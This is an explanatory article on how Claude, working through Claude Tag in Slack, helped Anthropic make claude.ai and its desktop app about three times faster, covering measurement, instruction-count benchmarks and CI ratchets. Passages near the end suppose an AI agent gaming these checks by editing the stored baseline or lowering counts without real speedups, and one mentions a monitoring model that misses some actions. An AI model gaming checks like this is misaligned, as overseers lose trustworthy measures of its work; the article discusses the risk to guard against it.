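# How Claude made claude.ai about three times faster in two weeks

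## The apps, the tools and how Anthropic wrote code before August 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude family of AI models, made its claude.ai website and Claude desktop app about three times faster in a two-week sprint, a short, fixed period of work toward one goal. Claude found the causes of delay and wrote the fixes, while engineers set the goals and approved every change. Together they merged more than 3,000 changes into the code of the two apps, and none caused an incident that customers noticed or forced a return to an earlier version. Three of the engineers, Wang, Attard and G. (2026), published the results in *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* on September 23, after the sprint's final measurements on August 27.

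### Two kinds of waiting

People can talk to Claude in a web browser at claude.ai or in the desktop app, which combines Chat, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Chat offers the same conversations as the website. Claude Code, released in February 2025, writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Optimize code efficiency quickly with Claude* (2025) describes it as an agentic tool, meaning that it takes a series of actions by itself, such as opening files and running tests, whereas a chatbot would only answer. Claude Cowork works in a similar way on office tasks, using a person's own files. All of these use a Claude model, but the apps themselves are ordinary software, with buttons, a sidebar, a list of old conversations and a composer, the box in which the user types.

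A user who sends Claude a message waits first for the app to put the message on the screen and pass the text to Anthropic's servers, and then for the model to read the text and write an answer. How long the answer takes depends on the model and on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it has to read and write, as Anthropic's developer guide *Reducing latency* explains. The sprint dealt with the app and didn't change the model's writing speed. When Wang and colleagues measured the delay in sending a message, they counted only the part that arose in the app on the user's side. For chat on the web, that part fell from 180 to 59 milliseconds. Someone who then waits ten seconds for a long answer will hardly notice the difference, but may well notice a faster app when opening the site or switching to an old conversation, where no model has to write anything.

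Anthropic also sped up its models, but separately. On September 22, the day before the engineers published their account, it released Claude Opus 5.5. The new model generates responses over 30% faster than its predecessor, Opus 5, according to *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026).

Much of the app's own delay comes from rendering, in which a browser turns code into a picture on the screen. The browser downloads a text file that describes the page, runs the programs that come with it, works out the size and position of each element, and draws the result. It repeats some of these steps whenever something on the page changes, such as when a few more words of an answer arrive. A page can also look finished before it works. The composer may be visible while the program behind it is still starting up, so typing has no effect. Wang and colleagues therefore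 timed a launch of claude.ai up to the moment when the user could type.

Waiting times vary with the computer, the network and the length of the conversation. The engineers summarized them with the 75th percentile, or p75, the time within which three-quarters of launches finish. Before the sprint, p75 for a fresh load of claude.ai was 3.1 seconds, so one launch in four took longer than that. A plain average would shift with a handful of very slow connections, and the median, or middle value, might not change if the app got faster only for the slower half of users.

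### From an edit to the user's screen

Programmers who work on an app together share one master copy of its code, which they normally don't edit directly. Instead, an engineer or Claude edits a separate copy and proposes the changes in a pull request, a page that shows each line added or removed and lets colleagues comment. Automatic tests, called CI (continuous integration) checks, then run on the proposal. The changes are merged, or added to the master copy, only after the proposal passes every required check and someone approves it.

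Each of the sprint's 3,000 changes is a merged pull request, which can be any size. *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions one of twenty lines that fixed a freeze of about a second. Others may have been one line long or thousands. The total therefore counts how many times the team changed the apps and doesn't measure how much code Claude wrote.

Merged code reaches users with the next deploy, when the company puts the new version on its servers or sends it out to installed apps. If the new version has a fault, the company can return everyone to the previous one. This is called a rollback, and it also removes everything else that was new in the release. Engineers who have doubts about a piece of code can instead put it behind a feature flag. The code ships turned off, and they can switch it on for chosen users, often the company's own staff first, and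 off again if something breaks, without releasing the app again. Anthropic's engineers did this with the riskier changes in August.

### Claude Tag

Claude worked on the apps from inside Slack, the workplace chat service, through a product called Claude Tag. Anthropic released it in beta to Team and Enterprise customers on June 23, seven weeks before the sprint began (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Tag*, 2026). Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code and Cowork, called the company's earlier products "very single-player" (Nolan, *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, 2026). In Claude Tag, by contrast, a whole team shares one Claude and can watch it work.

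Slack sorts conversation into channels, and replies to a message form a thread beneath it. When someone in a channel types @Claude and a task, Claude opens a session in a thread under that message, and Anthropic's servers create a sandbox for it, a temporary computer isolated from other work. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude starts a programming task by copying the code into the sandbox from GitHub, where many companies keep their master copies. It edits and runs the code there, then usually returns the result as a draft pull request, with a link in the thread. On longer jobs, it keeps a checklist in the thread and ticks off items as it completes them. Anyone in the channel can redirect the work by replying, or stop it by pressing a button. The sandbox disappears a few minutes after Claude finishes its turn, but the thread and Claude's record of it remain, and a new reply continues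 the session in a new sandbox.

Threads in the same channel have separate sessions and sandboxes, so half-finished edits in one cannot interfere with a test in another. This separation matters in a sprint with many projects, and Pogorelec reports that at one point more than 150 threads were running.

Besides the code in its sandbox, Claude needed data on how fast the apps ran for real users. Administrators connect outside tools to Claude Tag channel by channel, and Claude uses its own accounts to reach them, so everyone in a channel has the same access. Anthropic's overview page gives a made-up example in which a team complains that a checkout page feels slow. Claude fetches response times from Datadog, a service that collects measurements from running software, compares the morning's release with the main code, reproduces the slow database query and starts on a pull request with a fix. The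 August work followed a similar process and also used Datadog.

At a conference in the summer of 2026, Wu, Shihipar and Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture*, discussed two of the safeguards for letting an agent do all this for hours without a person at the keyboard. Claude Tag runs in what Anthropic calls Auto Mode, in which a second model checks proposed actions against the conversation so far. It lets Claude upload its edits if the user has asked for that, but should block the same command if the user has said not to. Wu acknowledged on stage that Auto Mode does not catch everything. The other safeguard keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. For remote work of this sort, Wu described an arrangement in which the agent sends Datadog a request with a dummy key, and a separate program swaps in the real one on the way out.

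A team can also give Claude standing instructions by stating them once in the channel. According to Anthropic's guide for new users, Claude saves them to its notes for that channel and applies them in everyone's threads there. Wu's example was an instruction to watch for bug reports, prepare fixes and alert the engineer who last worked on the affected code. Before the sprint, the engineers gave Claude a much broader standing instruction that put it in charge of everything to do with the speed of the website and the desktop app.

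Claude Tag is the arrangement of threads, sandboxes and connections, and different models can run in it. At launch it ran on Opus 4.8. Administrators choose a default model for each channel, and a line under every reply names the model that wrote it. For the sprint, Anthropic ran it on an internal research model that Wang and colleagues call "roughly comparable to Opus 5.5". Some coverage of the sprint wrongly treats Claude Tag itself as a model. *Claude AI más rápido* (Blanco, 2026), for instance, describes it as an internal research model comparable to Opus 5.5.

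The distinction affects what another company could have copied. In August, customers could buy Claude Tag but not that model, and Opus 5.5 came out only in late September. A test in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives some idea of what the model may have contributed. Asked to cut load times on every page of a web app, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller gains and changed how the app behaved. A team that had to find and remove such behavior changes by hand could not have merged thousands of fixes in two weeks. The internal model only "roughly" matched Opus 5.5, though, so it may have performed differently on this sort of work.

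### How Anthropic came to hand Claude its code

Until early 2025, people wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code. They might paste in a snippet from a chatbot, but Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. That began to change with Claude Code, which could run a program and try again if it failed.

Anthropic (2025) studied the change in August 2025, a year before the sprint, by surveying 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewing 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work and being 50% more productive because of it. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for the year before. Such self-reports deserve some suspicion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that experienced programmers working on code they knew well overestimated how much AI sped them up, and Anthropic cites this finding as a caveat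 to its own results. Anthropic also had data that did not come from self-reports. The number of pull requests merged per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code, though more pull requests do not necessarily mean more value.

In 2025, Anthropic's staff used Claude constantly but still supervised it closely. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Claude Code took about 20 actions before it needed a person's input, twice as many as six months earlier. Staff tended to delegate tasks that were dull, self-contained or, above all, easy to check, and kept design and other decisions that required taste. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Some of that work was fixing "papercuts", small annoyances that never become a priority. A slow app has many small delays of this kind, and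 a fix is easy to check by measuring whether the delay gets shorter.

Ten months later, at the launch of Claude Tag, Anthropic announced that an internal version of the product was creating 65% of its product team's code. Later accounts describe the figure differently. Nolan writes that Claude Tag approves and incorporates 65% of the changes the team submits. TechFinitive's *Introducing Slack’s newest team member* cites a video in which Lydia Hallie of the Claude Code team says it opens 65% of the product pull requests. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude Tag embeds Anthropic's AI in Slack* extends the figure to the company's "internal code". Wu probably gave the most exact version at the conference, saying that Claude Tag lands 65% of the pull requests on Wu's own product engineering team, not across all of Anthropic. Landing a pull request means that it ends up merged.

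As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged across Anthropic, according to *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic report on how far AI already speeds up the company's own work. This figure counts lines of code Claude wrote through any tool, while Wu's counts pull requests, so comparing the two doesn't show growth over time.

The share of code attributed to AI depends heavily on which code is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an outside analysis that predates the 80% figure, disputed a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was writing 90% of the code there. Redwood Research put the share of merged lines at more like 50%. Its estimate came closer to 90% only when it included all code that was of any use, such as scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Anthropic now makes the same distinction.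 Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experiments, whereas the 80% covers only lines that went into production, the code that runs the company's products and systems. The 80% figure is, if anything, low, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining fifth includes files that other programs generated. *RSI Is the New AGI* notes that in April 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for code that OpenAI's models wrote or helped to write.

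Output rose as Claude wrote a larger share of the code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and a good engineer sometimes improves a program by deleting them. One employee reported personally writing no code for about five months. By then review had become the slow step, because people struggled to read code as fast as Claude produced it.

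The closest precedent for the sprint came in April 2026, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of API errors, which are failed requests from one program to another. The errors fell by a factor of 1,000. The engineer who oversaw Claude estimated that a human would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic explains that fixing other people's bugs is slow because a person must first understand the unfamiliar code, and few people can keep so much of it in their heads at once.

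Four years is roughly a thousand working days, so the estimate works out to a little over one day per fix for one person. That is a believable pace for fixing bugs in unfamiliar code. It also suggests that a good engineer could have made most of the fixes one at a time, and that the gain came from completing hundreds of them in a month.

The estimate is still one person's guess about work that nobody had done by hand, although *RSI Is the New AGI* credits it to "engineers" in the plural. A team of eight might have finished in six months, but Anthropic probably would not have spared one. The company offers the episode as an example of work that would not have happened at all without Claude, so the realistic alternative to those 800 fixes was a system that kept failing. The thousandfold drop in errors is more reliable than the estimate because it compares failures before and after and does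 not depend on imagining what a human would have done.

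## Setting targets and meeting them in three days

Users had been telling Anthropic that claude.ai was slow, and Wang and colleagues agreed. Before the sprint, the engineers opened a Slack channel for the problem, added Claude, and posted standing instructions that read like a job description. Claude's duties included watching each deploy for regressions, which are changes that make something slower. It also had to check whether the apps' telemetry, the data they automatically send back about how they run, was accurate and complete, and maintain the dashboards that display it.

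Under the instructions, Claude was to fix the problems it noticed, along with anything easy, but propose bigger projects to its human teammates. The engineers wrote that they ultimately wanted Claude to be "as autonomous as possible" in the channel, but that they knew this wasn't possible yet.

To watch every deploy, Claude has to act without being asked each time. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Tag can run a task on a schedule, and it can follow a pull request and act when the request changes. To check that Claude remembers an instruction, Anthropic suggests asking it what it remembers about the channel.

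### Four journeys and thirteen timings

The engineers then asked Claude to find out what people mostly do in the apps. Claude got the usage data from Datadog through an MCP server, which uses a common standard to connect AI models to outside tools. It identified four user journeys that together make up 95% of user activity: launching the app, starting a conversation, loading an existing one, and sending a message.

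The 95% is a share of what people do, not of the time they spend waiting. A rare action that takes ten seconds could annoy people more than a common one that takes half a second. But common actions are a sensible place to start, because a small speedup helps every time anyone clicks on an old conversation.

The same journey uses different code on the web and on the desktop, and in Chat, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, so the four journeys needed thirteen measurements.

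| Journey | What the team timed | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Launching the app | claude.ai on a fresh load; the desktop app from a cold start | 2 |
| Starting a conversation | Chat on the web; Chat on the desktop; Claude Code | 3 |
| Loading a conversation | Chat on the web; Chat on the desktop; Claude Code; Claude Cowork sessions in the cloud | 4 |
| Sending a message | Chat on the web; Chat on the desktop; Claude Code; Claude Cowork sessions in the cloud | 4 |

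To get a baseline for each, the team added instrumentation, code that records the time at chosen moments, until it could compare all thirteen directly. Every timing starts with a user action, such as a click, so that it includes any delay before the app contacts the server. It ends when the result is on the screen, because the app may still have a lot of drawing to do after the data arrives.

The instrumentation also measures time on the user's device separately from time on Anthropic's servers. Suppose an old conversation takes 600 milliseconds to open, 350 of them on the server. If the total rises to 800 the next day and the server time rises to 550, the slowdown came from the server, not from the latest change to the app. Without the split, Claude might have spent a night looking for the fault in the app.

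OpenAI also times page loads on its users' own devices. *Reverse Engineering ChatGPT Web* (Brotzky, 2026) found that the code chatgpt.com sends to browsers records, for every visitor, when the page's HTML (the text file that describes it) starts to run and when the next frame appears on the screen.

### Adding up the milliseconds

The engineers picked about twenty projects, each aimed at one journey. Claude estimated how many milliseconds each project would save, and the team added up the estimates to set its targets. Some projects were fairly large, and the engineers thought they could probably finish most of the list in two weeks. By day three they had met twelve of the thirteen targets.

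The engineers clearly overestimated how long the work would take, since the planned projects were done early. Their sense of what fits into two weeks probably came from projects in which people wrote the code and could work on only a few things at a time.

Claude's estimates of the savings are harder to judge. Adding up such estimates would normally give a target that is too ambitious, because delays overlap. If a page waits for two simultaneous downloads, one taking 900 milliseconds and the other 800, cutting 300 from the longer one saves only 100, because the page still has to wait for the other. Two projects may also remove the same delay, which the sum then counts twice. The team still met nearly all its targets very early, which suggests that many of the individual estimates were too low.

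While the planned projects were under way, Claude was also proposing work that wasn't on the list, and this work helped the results far exceed the original targets. Some of the savings in the first three days may have come from it, so the estimates for the listed projects could still have been about right. Either way, the targets were only as demanding as the estimates behind them, so meeting them early doesn't by itself show that the apps had become fast.

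### Typing while the app starts

Two of the planned projects dealt with app startup. The one for the website changed what a user can do before the app has fully started.

According to Brotzky, claude.ai was a client-side rendered app in July 2026. In such an app, the browser first receives a nearly empty HTML file, then downloads JavaScript programs that build the page on the user's computer. Claude.ai's programs use React, a library for building pages from components such as a button, a sidebar or a composer. The user can't type a message until React has started and built the composer.

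The fix put a static composer, a plain copy of the text box, directly into the HTML. Browsers can show a simple text box and accept typing without running JavaScript, so the user can start writing a question while React is still loading. React has as much to do as before, but the team timed a web launch only until the user could type. This change alone could therefore shorten the measured time a good deal, even if the rest of the page appeared no sooner.

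The handover from the static composer to the real one is difficult because when an app first draws a page with React, React clears any HTML already inside the part of the page it manages. This could delete the static composer along with a half-written question. Developers can avoid this with hydration, in which React keeps the existing HTML and attaches the app's logic to it. They can also put the static composer outside React's part of the page and copy the text across. ChatGPT already had a similar system, in which the server sends a static placeholder that looks the same as the real composer, and the full text editor takes over once the browser has downloaded it.

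Hydration only works properly if the HTML matches what React would have drawn. If it doesn't, React logs an error, according to GreatFrontEnd, a site for web developers. Anyone who redesigns the composer therefore has to update the static copy too. Someone who types a short message and quickly presses Enter may get no response, because sending it requires the program that is still starting. Claude.ai, unlike ChatGPT, requires an account, so the page also has to handle a visitor who starts typing but turns out to be logged out.

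### Compiling the desktop app's code in advance

The desktop app runs on Electron, a framework that packages a web app with its own copy of Chromium, the browser that Google Chrome is based on. An Electron app consists of several programs, called processes, that run side by side. The main process starts first and opens the windows, and processes called renderers draw what appears in them.

JavaScript reaches the computer as text. V8, the engine that runs it in Chrome and Electron, has to parse the text and compile it into instructions immediately before running it. V8's *Code caching* describes this work as a considerable overhead. A code cache stores the compiled result so that V8 can load it next time.

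Chrome automatically saves compiled code for websites. V8's *Code caching for JavaScript developers* explains that the browser downloads and compiles a script on the first visit, compiles it again and saves the result on the second, and skips the compiling from the third visit on. Blink, the part of Chrome that draws web pages, manages these saved files. Electron's main process doesn't contain Blink, so the Claude app's main process compiled its code from scratch at each launch. The fix was to compile the code once on Anthropic's computers and ship the result with the app, so that users no longer had to wait for it to compile.

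Electron (2026) had recently made the same kind of change to the framework's own scripts. In one type of renderer, the delay these scripts added before the first picture fell from about 9.8 milliseconds to 6.4. A cache that covered only the top level of the code, and not the functions inside it, reduced the delay to 7.4. In the main process, most of the startup time went into running setup code, which a code cache can't speed up. Electron saved about 50 milliseconds there by storing a snapshot of an environment that had already finished its setup.

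Anthropic's scripts are probably much longer than Electron's, so a cache should save more time on them. But a quarter of cold starts took longer than six seconds before the sprint, and compiling probably didn't account for most of that time.

Samuel Attard wrote the code behind Electron's startup improvements, and his *perf* changes went into several versions of the framework. He is probably the Sam Attard who took part in Anthropic's sprint. If so, someone on the team knew from recent experience what a code cache could do, which would help explain how the team had a good list of projects before Claude had proposed any.

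A code cache can also stop working without anyone noticing. V8 accepts a cache only if the same version and configuration of the engine produced it. Otherwise, it compiles the text as if no cache existed, and Electron warns that it does so silently. A routine update could thus undo the improvement, with a slower launch as the only symptom. The cache also makes the app bigger. Bun is a rival JavaScript tool with a different engine, and its manual, *Bytecode Caching*, advises developers to skip such files where size matters.

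Developers also have to build a separate cache for each kind of computer. On August 24, in the second week of the sprint, Electron adopted a tool for this from the developer MarshallOfSound. The tool, *build* (2026), lets a developer make main-process caches for Electron apps on Windows, macOS and Linux from one machine. It came too late to help with the targets Anthropic met on day three, but it would make such a cache easier to maintain.

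On the website, the sprint may have made V8's automatic cache less useful for a while. When a script changes, browsers discard the compiled copy and compile the new version. For this reason, the V8 team suggests that developers consider limiting the number of releases per week. Anthropic was merging more than 200 changes a day on average, so browsers loading claude.ai in those two weeks probably had to compile more code than usual.

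### Switching between conversations

When a user of claude.ai clicks on an old conversation, React replaces parts of the current page instead of having the browser load a new one. The other three planned fixes that Wang and colleagues describe made this faster.

One change left the composer in place. In React, mounting a component means adding it to the page, and unmounting means removing it. Unmounting also removes the component's event handlers, which respond to clicks and keystrokes, and its state, the data it currently holds, according to React's documentation on removing an entire app from a page. An app that unmounts the composer whenever the user leaves a conversation has to build an identical-looking one moments later. A modern composer can take a lot of work to build. ChatGPT's, for example, is a complete rich-text editor.

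Keeping the composer mounted removes that work, but a half-written message or an attached file could then carry over from one conversation to another. To prevent this, the developers have to write code that clears it or stores it with the conversation where it belongs.

Another fix, called prefetching, started loading a session when the user moved the pointer over it in the list. The app fetches the same data, only earlier, so the user waits less after clicking. If fetching a session takes 500 milliseconds and the pointer rests on its title for 200 milliseconds before the click, the user waits for the remaining 300. The team measured from the click, which left out the first 200 milliseconds. That seems fair, since the user wasn't waiting yet.

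Prefetching on hover also loads sessions nobody opens. A pointer moving down the sidebar may cross ten titles, and each could trigger a request that uses the servers and the user's connection. Developers can reduce this waste by having the app wait briefly before fetching, but the delay shortens the head start. A session may also change between the fetch and the click, in which case the app has to check for new messages or show an old version. Prefetching on hover doesn't help people on touchscreens, who have no pointer.

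Brotzky found that ChatGPT prefetches according to a plan for each user, which OpenAI's server sends to the browser with the page. The plan includes whether to load the conversation history and starred conversations in advance. Prefetching can therefore begin before the user has moved the mouse, but the plan is a guess about what the user will want. Hovering comes later but is a much better clue.

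The last of the planned fixes cut re-renders of the sidebar by 90%. In a re-render, React runs a component's code again to work out how the component should look, then compares the result with the previous one to decide which parts of the page to keep and which to rebuild. Often nothing on the screen changes, but the computer has still done the calculation. A sidebar with hundreds of old conversations can take a while to recalculate, and because a web page does most of its work one step at a time, this may delay the conversation the user has just clicked on.

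Avoiding these re-renders has no downside as long as they were unnecessary. If developers prevent a necessary one, the sidebar may keep showing an old title after the user renames a conversation. The 90% is a reduction in the number of re-renders, which is a poor guide to how much sooner a conversation opens. If re-renders had taken up 50 milliseconds of a half-second wait, removing nine-tenths of them would save 45 milliseconds, or 9% of the wait.

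### Why the targets fell so quickly, and what came next

All of these fixes used known techniques. ChatGPT had a static composer and prefetching by July. V8 has let other programs use its code cache since version 4.2, released in 2015. Leaving a component mounted and avoiding needless re-renders are standard React advice. Claude.ai evidently had many well-understood improvements left to make, which is probably the main reason the first targets were met so quickly. A team that had already spent a year on its app's speed would have had fewer left.

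Anthropic had already worked on the problem before August. Earlier in 2026, it switched claude.ai from pages that a server assembles for each request to ready-made files, which cut the time to first byte by 65%, according to besthub.dev's *Claude.ai Drops SSR, Embraces Vite*. Time to first byte measures only how long the page's file takes to begin arriving, and in a client-side rendered app the screen can stay blank until the JavaScript has run. The 65% cut therefore doesn't show that most users looked at a blank screen for about two-thirds less time, as the article concludes.

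Brotzky thought this design made sense for claude.ai because all its users have accounts. OpenAI wants people without accounts to be able to try ChatGPT within seconds, so it has a strong reason to speed up the first load. An app whose users have already signed up, and may keep it open all day, can go longer without fixing a slow start.

By day three, the team had met most of its original goals with more than a week to go. It had left room from the start for Claude to suggest further work, and those suggestions had quickly grown into full projects. The engineers set new targets and asked Claude for more ideas. One of them wrote in the channel that the team had taken on nearly every project on the first list and others besides. The engineer asked what they hadn't explored, where the biggest opportunity now was, and which numbers they could "hill climb" on, meaning improve through repeated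 small changes. People had picked the first twenty projects by hand, but this time the engineer left the choice much more open, telling Claude, "i am open to WACKY ideas".

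## Measuring speed by counting operations instead of timing them

Claude could work on the new ideas for hours without a person, even overnight, but it had no quick way to find out which worked, because timings from users' devices arrive only after a deploy. Wang and colleagues wanted Claude to try out ideas faster than Anthropic released new versions of the apps, so they looked for measurements that Claude could take on a test computer before a release.

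The same code rarely takes the same time to run twice, so timing it before and after an edit is an unreliable way for Claude to measure the edit's effect in the lab. This elapsed time, called wall-clock time, varies because other programs compete for the processor, the processor slows down when it gets hot, and data that sat in fast memory during one run may have to come from slower memory in the next.

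### How noise hides a small gain

Suppose a routine takes 100 milliseconds on average, and a fix cuts that by 2%, to 98. Timings on the test computer have a standard deviation of 5%, so about a third of runs differ from the average by more than 5 milliseconds. If Claude times each version once, the difference between the two timings has a standard deviation of about 7 milliseconds (5 × √2), more than three times the gain. The faster version will look slower in about 39% of such comparisons.

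Averaging more runs reduces the noise, but only with the square root of the number of runs. For an 80% chance of detecting the 2% gain at the usual 5% significance level, Claude would need about 100 runs of each version. Detecting a 1% gain would take about 400. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the computer heats up during the night, whichever version Claude tests later will look slower, however often it repeats the test.

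Noise does the most damage in hill climbing. If Claude kept every edit that came out faster in a single comparison, it would keep half of the edits that don't affect speed and almost 40% of those that make the code 2% slower. By morning it would have accumulated many useless edits.

The 5% is invented, but errors of this size occur even in careful work. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents speed up scientific programs. To check their timing, they ran all 32 original programs through the test unmodified, once each. The typical result was almost exactly right, but one program measured about 8% slower even though its code had not changed.

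### What Claude counted instead

Sam Attard asked Claude in the channel what they could use instead of wall-clock time, and whether they could count JavaScript instructions. Eight minutes later Claude answered that they could, at least for hot paths written purely in JavaScript. A hot path is code whose speed matters most because it runs very often or at a critical moment.

Claude proposed running each benchmark under Valgrind, a tool that executes a program on a simulated processor and can count every instruction. An instruction is a single step for the processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. The JavaScript would run in Node, which uses the V8 engine without a browser. Node's "--predictable" option makes V8 work on one thread in a repeatable order, instead of spreading some of the work over several threads. Claude would then compare the instruction count with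 a baseline stored alongside the code.

This count is deterministic, meaning it comes out the same, or nearly the same, each time the same code runs. If the made-up routine executes 100 million instructions and the fix removes 2% of them, the count will be 98 million on every later run. Claude summed up the advantage as "one run, no statistics needed". Programs run many times slower under Valgrind, but that doesn't affect the number of instructions they execute.

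Much of an app's work happens in the browser, though, and Claude reported that it couldn't count instructions in Chromium. It suggested counting larger events there, such as React commits and DOM mutations. A React commit is when React applies its calculated changes to the page, and a DOM mutation is a change to the browser's internal tree of everything on the page.

| Count | What it captures | What it leaves out |
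|---|---|---|
| Processor instructions, in Node | All the computing in a routine, down to very small savings | Waiting for memory, the network or a server; everything the browser draws |
| React commits per interaction | How often React updates the page after one click or keystroke | The size of each update |
| Function calls, from V8's coverage tool | Code that runs again and again for a single action | How long each call takes |
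| Style recalculations and layouts | How often the browser works out afresh what elements look like and where they go | How many elements it goes through each time |
| DOM mutations | Each addition, removal or alteration of an element | The cost of drawing it; calculations that leave the page unchanged |

These counts are good at exposing repeated work. Suppose a program changes the text of an element and then reads its new height, and does this for each of fifty elements in turn. The browser has to redo the layout before it can return each height. If the program makes all the changes before reading any heights, the browser needs only one layout. On a fast laptop, the difference in time might be too small to distinguish from normal variation between runs, but the layout count falls from fifty to one.

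Counts don't show how much work each event takes. A commit that updates a single word counts as much as one that rebuilds a conversation of a thousand messages, so an engineer could halve the number of commits and leave the slow one in place. The counts in the table also don't cover the wait for a server, which the team still had to time.

Seven minutes after Claude replied, Attard told it to explore Valgrind in one thread and each of the browser counts in a new one. According to Blanco, five threads were soon running at once, each on a different measure.

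### Half the instructions, a fifth of the time

The most detailed result is for a routine that assembles a conversation's messages into a tree before the app shows them. The tree is needed because a conversation can branch when a user edits an earlier question and gets a different answer. Claude examined the routine under Valgrind and found that a quarter of the instructions went into dictionary lookups, which search a table for the entry that belongs to a name. The code was looking up the same message's ID three times. Blanco reports that an hour later Claude had cut the routine's instructions by 48% and its running time by 78%.

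Removing all the lookups would have saved only 25% of the instructions, so Claude must have cut other work too. The instruction count fell by 48%, while the running time fell by 78%, which made the routine about 4.5 times as fast. The average time per instruction therefore fell by 58%.

The simplest explanation is that Claude removed unusually slow instructions. If the 52 units of instructions that remained ran no faster than before, the 48 that Claude removed had been taking 78 units of time, or about 1.6 each, nearly four times the average for the rest.

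Counting instructions can understate how long a dictionary lookup takes. Bernstein (2026) explains in *Objects, attributes, maps, oh my!* why engines such as V8 do so much to avoid these lookups. The processor has to fetch the table's address from memory before it can start fetching anything from the table. Each fetch may also miss the cache, the small, fast memory next to the processor, and have to go to main memory. A fetch from main memory can take a hundred times as long as an addition, but each counts as one instruction.

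V8 normally avoids the search by storing the layout of the objects that a line of code handles, so it can go straight to the right place. The lookups in the message tree were megamorphic, meaning that so many kinds of object had passed through the same line that V8 had stopped recording their layouts and used a slower, general method instead.

Other causes may have added to the gap. JavaScript engines use garbage collection, periodically finding data that the program no longer needs and freeing the memory. A routine that creates fewer temporary objects reduces this work, which is slow per instruction for the same reason as a lookup: it consists largely of following references through memory. V8 also compiles functions that run often into faster code, but only if they behave predictably. A small edit can let V8 optimize a function that it previously couldn't, which changes the count and the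 time by different proportions.

On another hot path, which scans status lines in Claude Code, Claude cut the instructions by 31% and the time fell by 44%, making the code about 1.8 times as fast. The time per instruction fell by only 19%, so the relationship between instruction count and time varies even within one project. In both cases the count understated the gain, but it can also overstate one. Willison describes a project in which Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, the company's software for filling web page templates with data. Memory allocations, the program's requests for new blocks of memory, fell by 61%, while Liquid became 53% faster, which means that its running time fell by at most 53%.

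Claude can therefore use an instruction count to tell reliably that an edit removed some work. Someone still has to time the edit to learn how much time it saves, but this is easy when the saving is as large as 78%, because the noise that hides a 2% gain is too small to hide it.

### A check that keeps the gain

Pogorelec reports that after Claude sped up the routine, a CI check failed any change that pushed the instruction count back up. Programmers call this a ratchet because it lets the count go down but not up.

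Wall-clock time would have made a poor ratchet. On the made-up computer from before, a check that rejected any change timed at more than 5% above the average would reject about 16% of harmless changes. With more than 200 changes a day during the sprint, that is over thirty false alarms daily, and engineers would soon learn to ignore them. Raising the limit to 15% would almost eliminate the false alarms, but most changes that made the code 10% slower would pass. A noisy check would probably also miss 1% slowdowns, and seventy of those together double the running time. Blanco's practical rule is to block changes automatically only on numbers that stay the same from run to run, and to use numbers that vary only to alert a person to take a look.

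A check this strict will also fail some changes that the team wants, because new features usually add instructions. Someone then has to raise the baseline. A new version of Node can also change the count, even if the app's own code stays the same. The baseline is stored in the shared code, so a reviewer can see in the pull request when someone raises it. This matters when an AI agent writes the changes, because the easiest way to pass the check is to edit the number. In the sprint, an engineer had to approve every change, including any to the baseline.

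The check also covers only what the benchmark runs. If the test conversation has fifty messages, the check will miss a change that causes severe slowdowns only in much longer ones, such as those with five thousand.

### Lower counts that help nobody

A drawback of counting instructions is that an agent told to lower the count may do so without making the app faster for users. It can speed up code that wasn't causing the delay. It can replace many quick instructions with a few slow ones, for instance by storing results in a table so large that every lookup has to go to main memory. Or it can move work out of the part that the benchmark covers, so that the user waits just as long a moment later.

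Anthropic tested the benchmarks before relying on them. According to Blanco, the team required data showing that an improvement on each new benchmark in the lab led to a real improvement in response time, and dropped the benchmarks that failed this test. In *Speed as an engineering discipline, not a vibe*, the pseudonymous blogger claudenews (2026) gives the same account of the method and calls it the part most worth copying, but would like to know how often the counts misled the team. The blogger expects other companies would have many false starts before they had a set of counts they could trust.

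This answers part of the objection well. It rules out counts that have nothing to do with speed, such as the number of commits on a page where drawing is the slow part. But a count that tracked response time on Monday may no longer do so on Friday, after Claude has spent four nights lowering it. The first improvements to a routine usually remove real waste, which helps users. Once that waste is gone, a larger share of the remaining ways to lower the count are tricks that affect only the benchmark. A careful team would therefore repeat the comparison with real timings as the work went on.

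Lab conditions can also mislead by accident. Liu and colleagues ran one version of GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, under four combinations of build and runtime settings. It ran from 0.29 to 2.1 times as fast as the original, with no difference in the source code. Node in predictable mode on a simulated processor is also an unusual setting, so an edit that helps there may do less in a user's browser.

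An agent that tests edits one at a time and discards those without an immediate benefit can also reject good ideas. In a program that simulates quantum circuits, Liu and colleagues found that loading certain software libraries later made the program only 1.01 times as fast. After another edit had made those libraries unnecessary for most of the work, the same change made the program about 6.4 times as fast.

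### How well AI agents optimize code

Researchers have built several benchmarks for speeding up code, and nearly all of them measure running time. *GSO* (2025) takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. An agent gets the code as it stood before a human programmer sped it up, along with tests of speed and correctness, and has to match the speed the programmer reached. The agents of spring 2025 fell far short. SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency also start from improvements that people made. SWE-Perf tells the agent which functions to speed up, while SWE-fficiency gives it a slow workload and requires it to find the cause.

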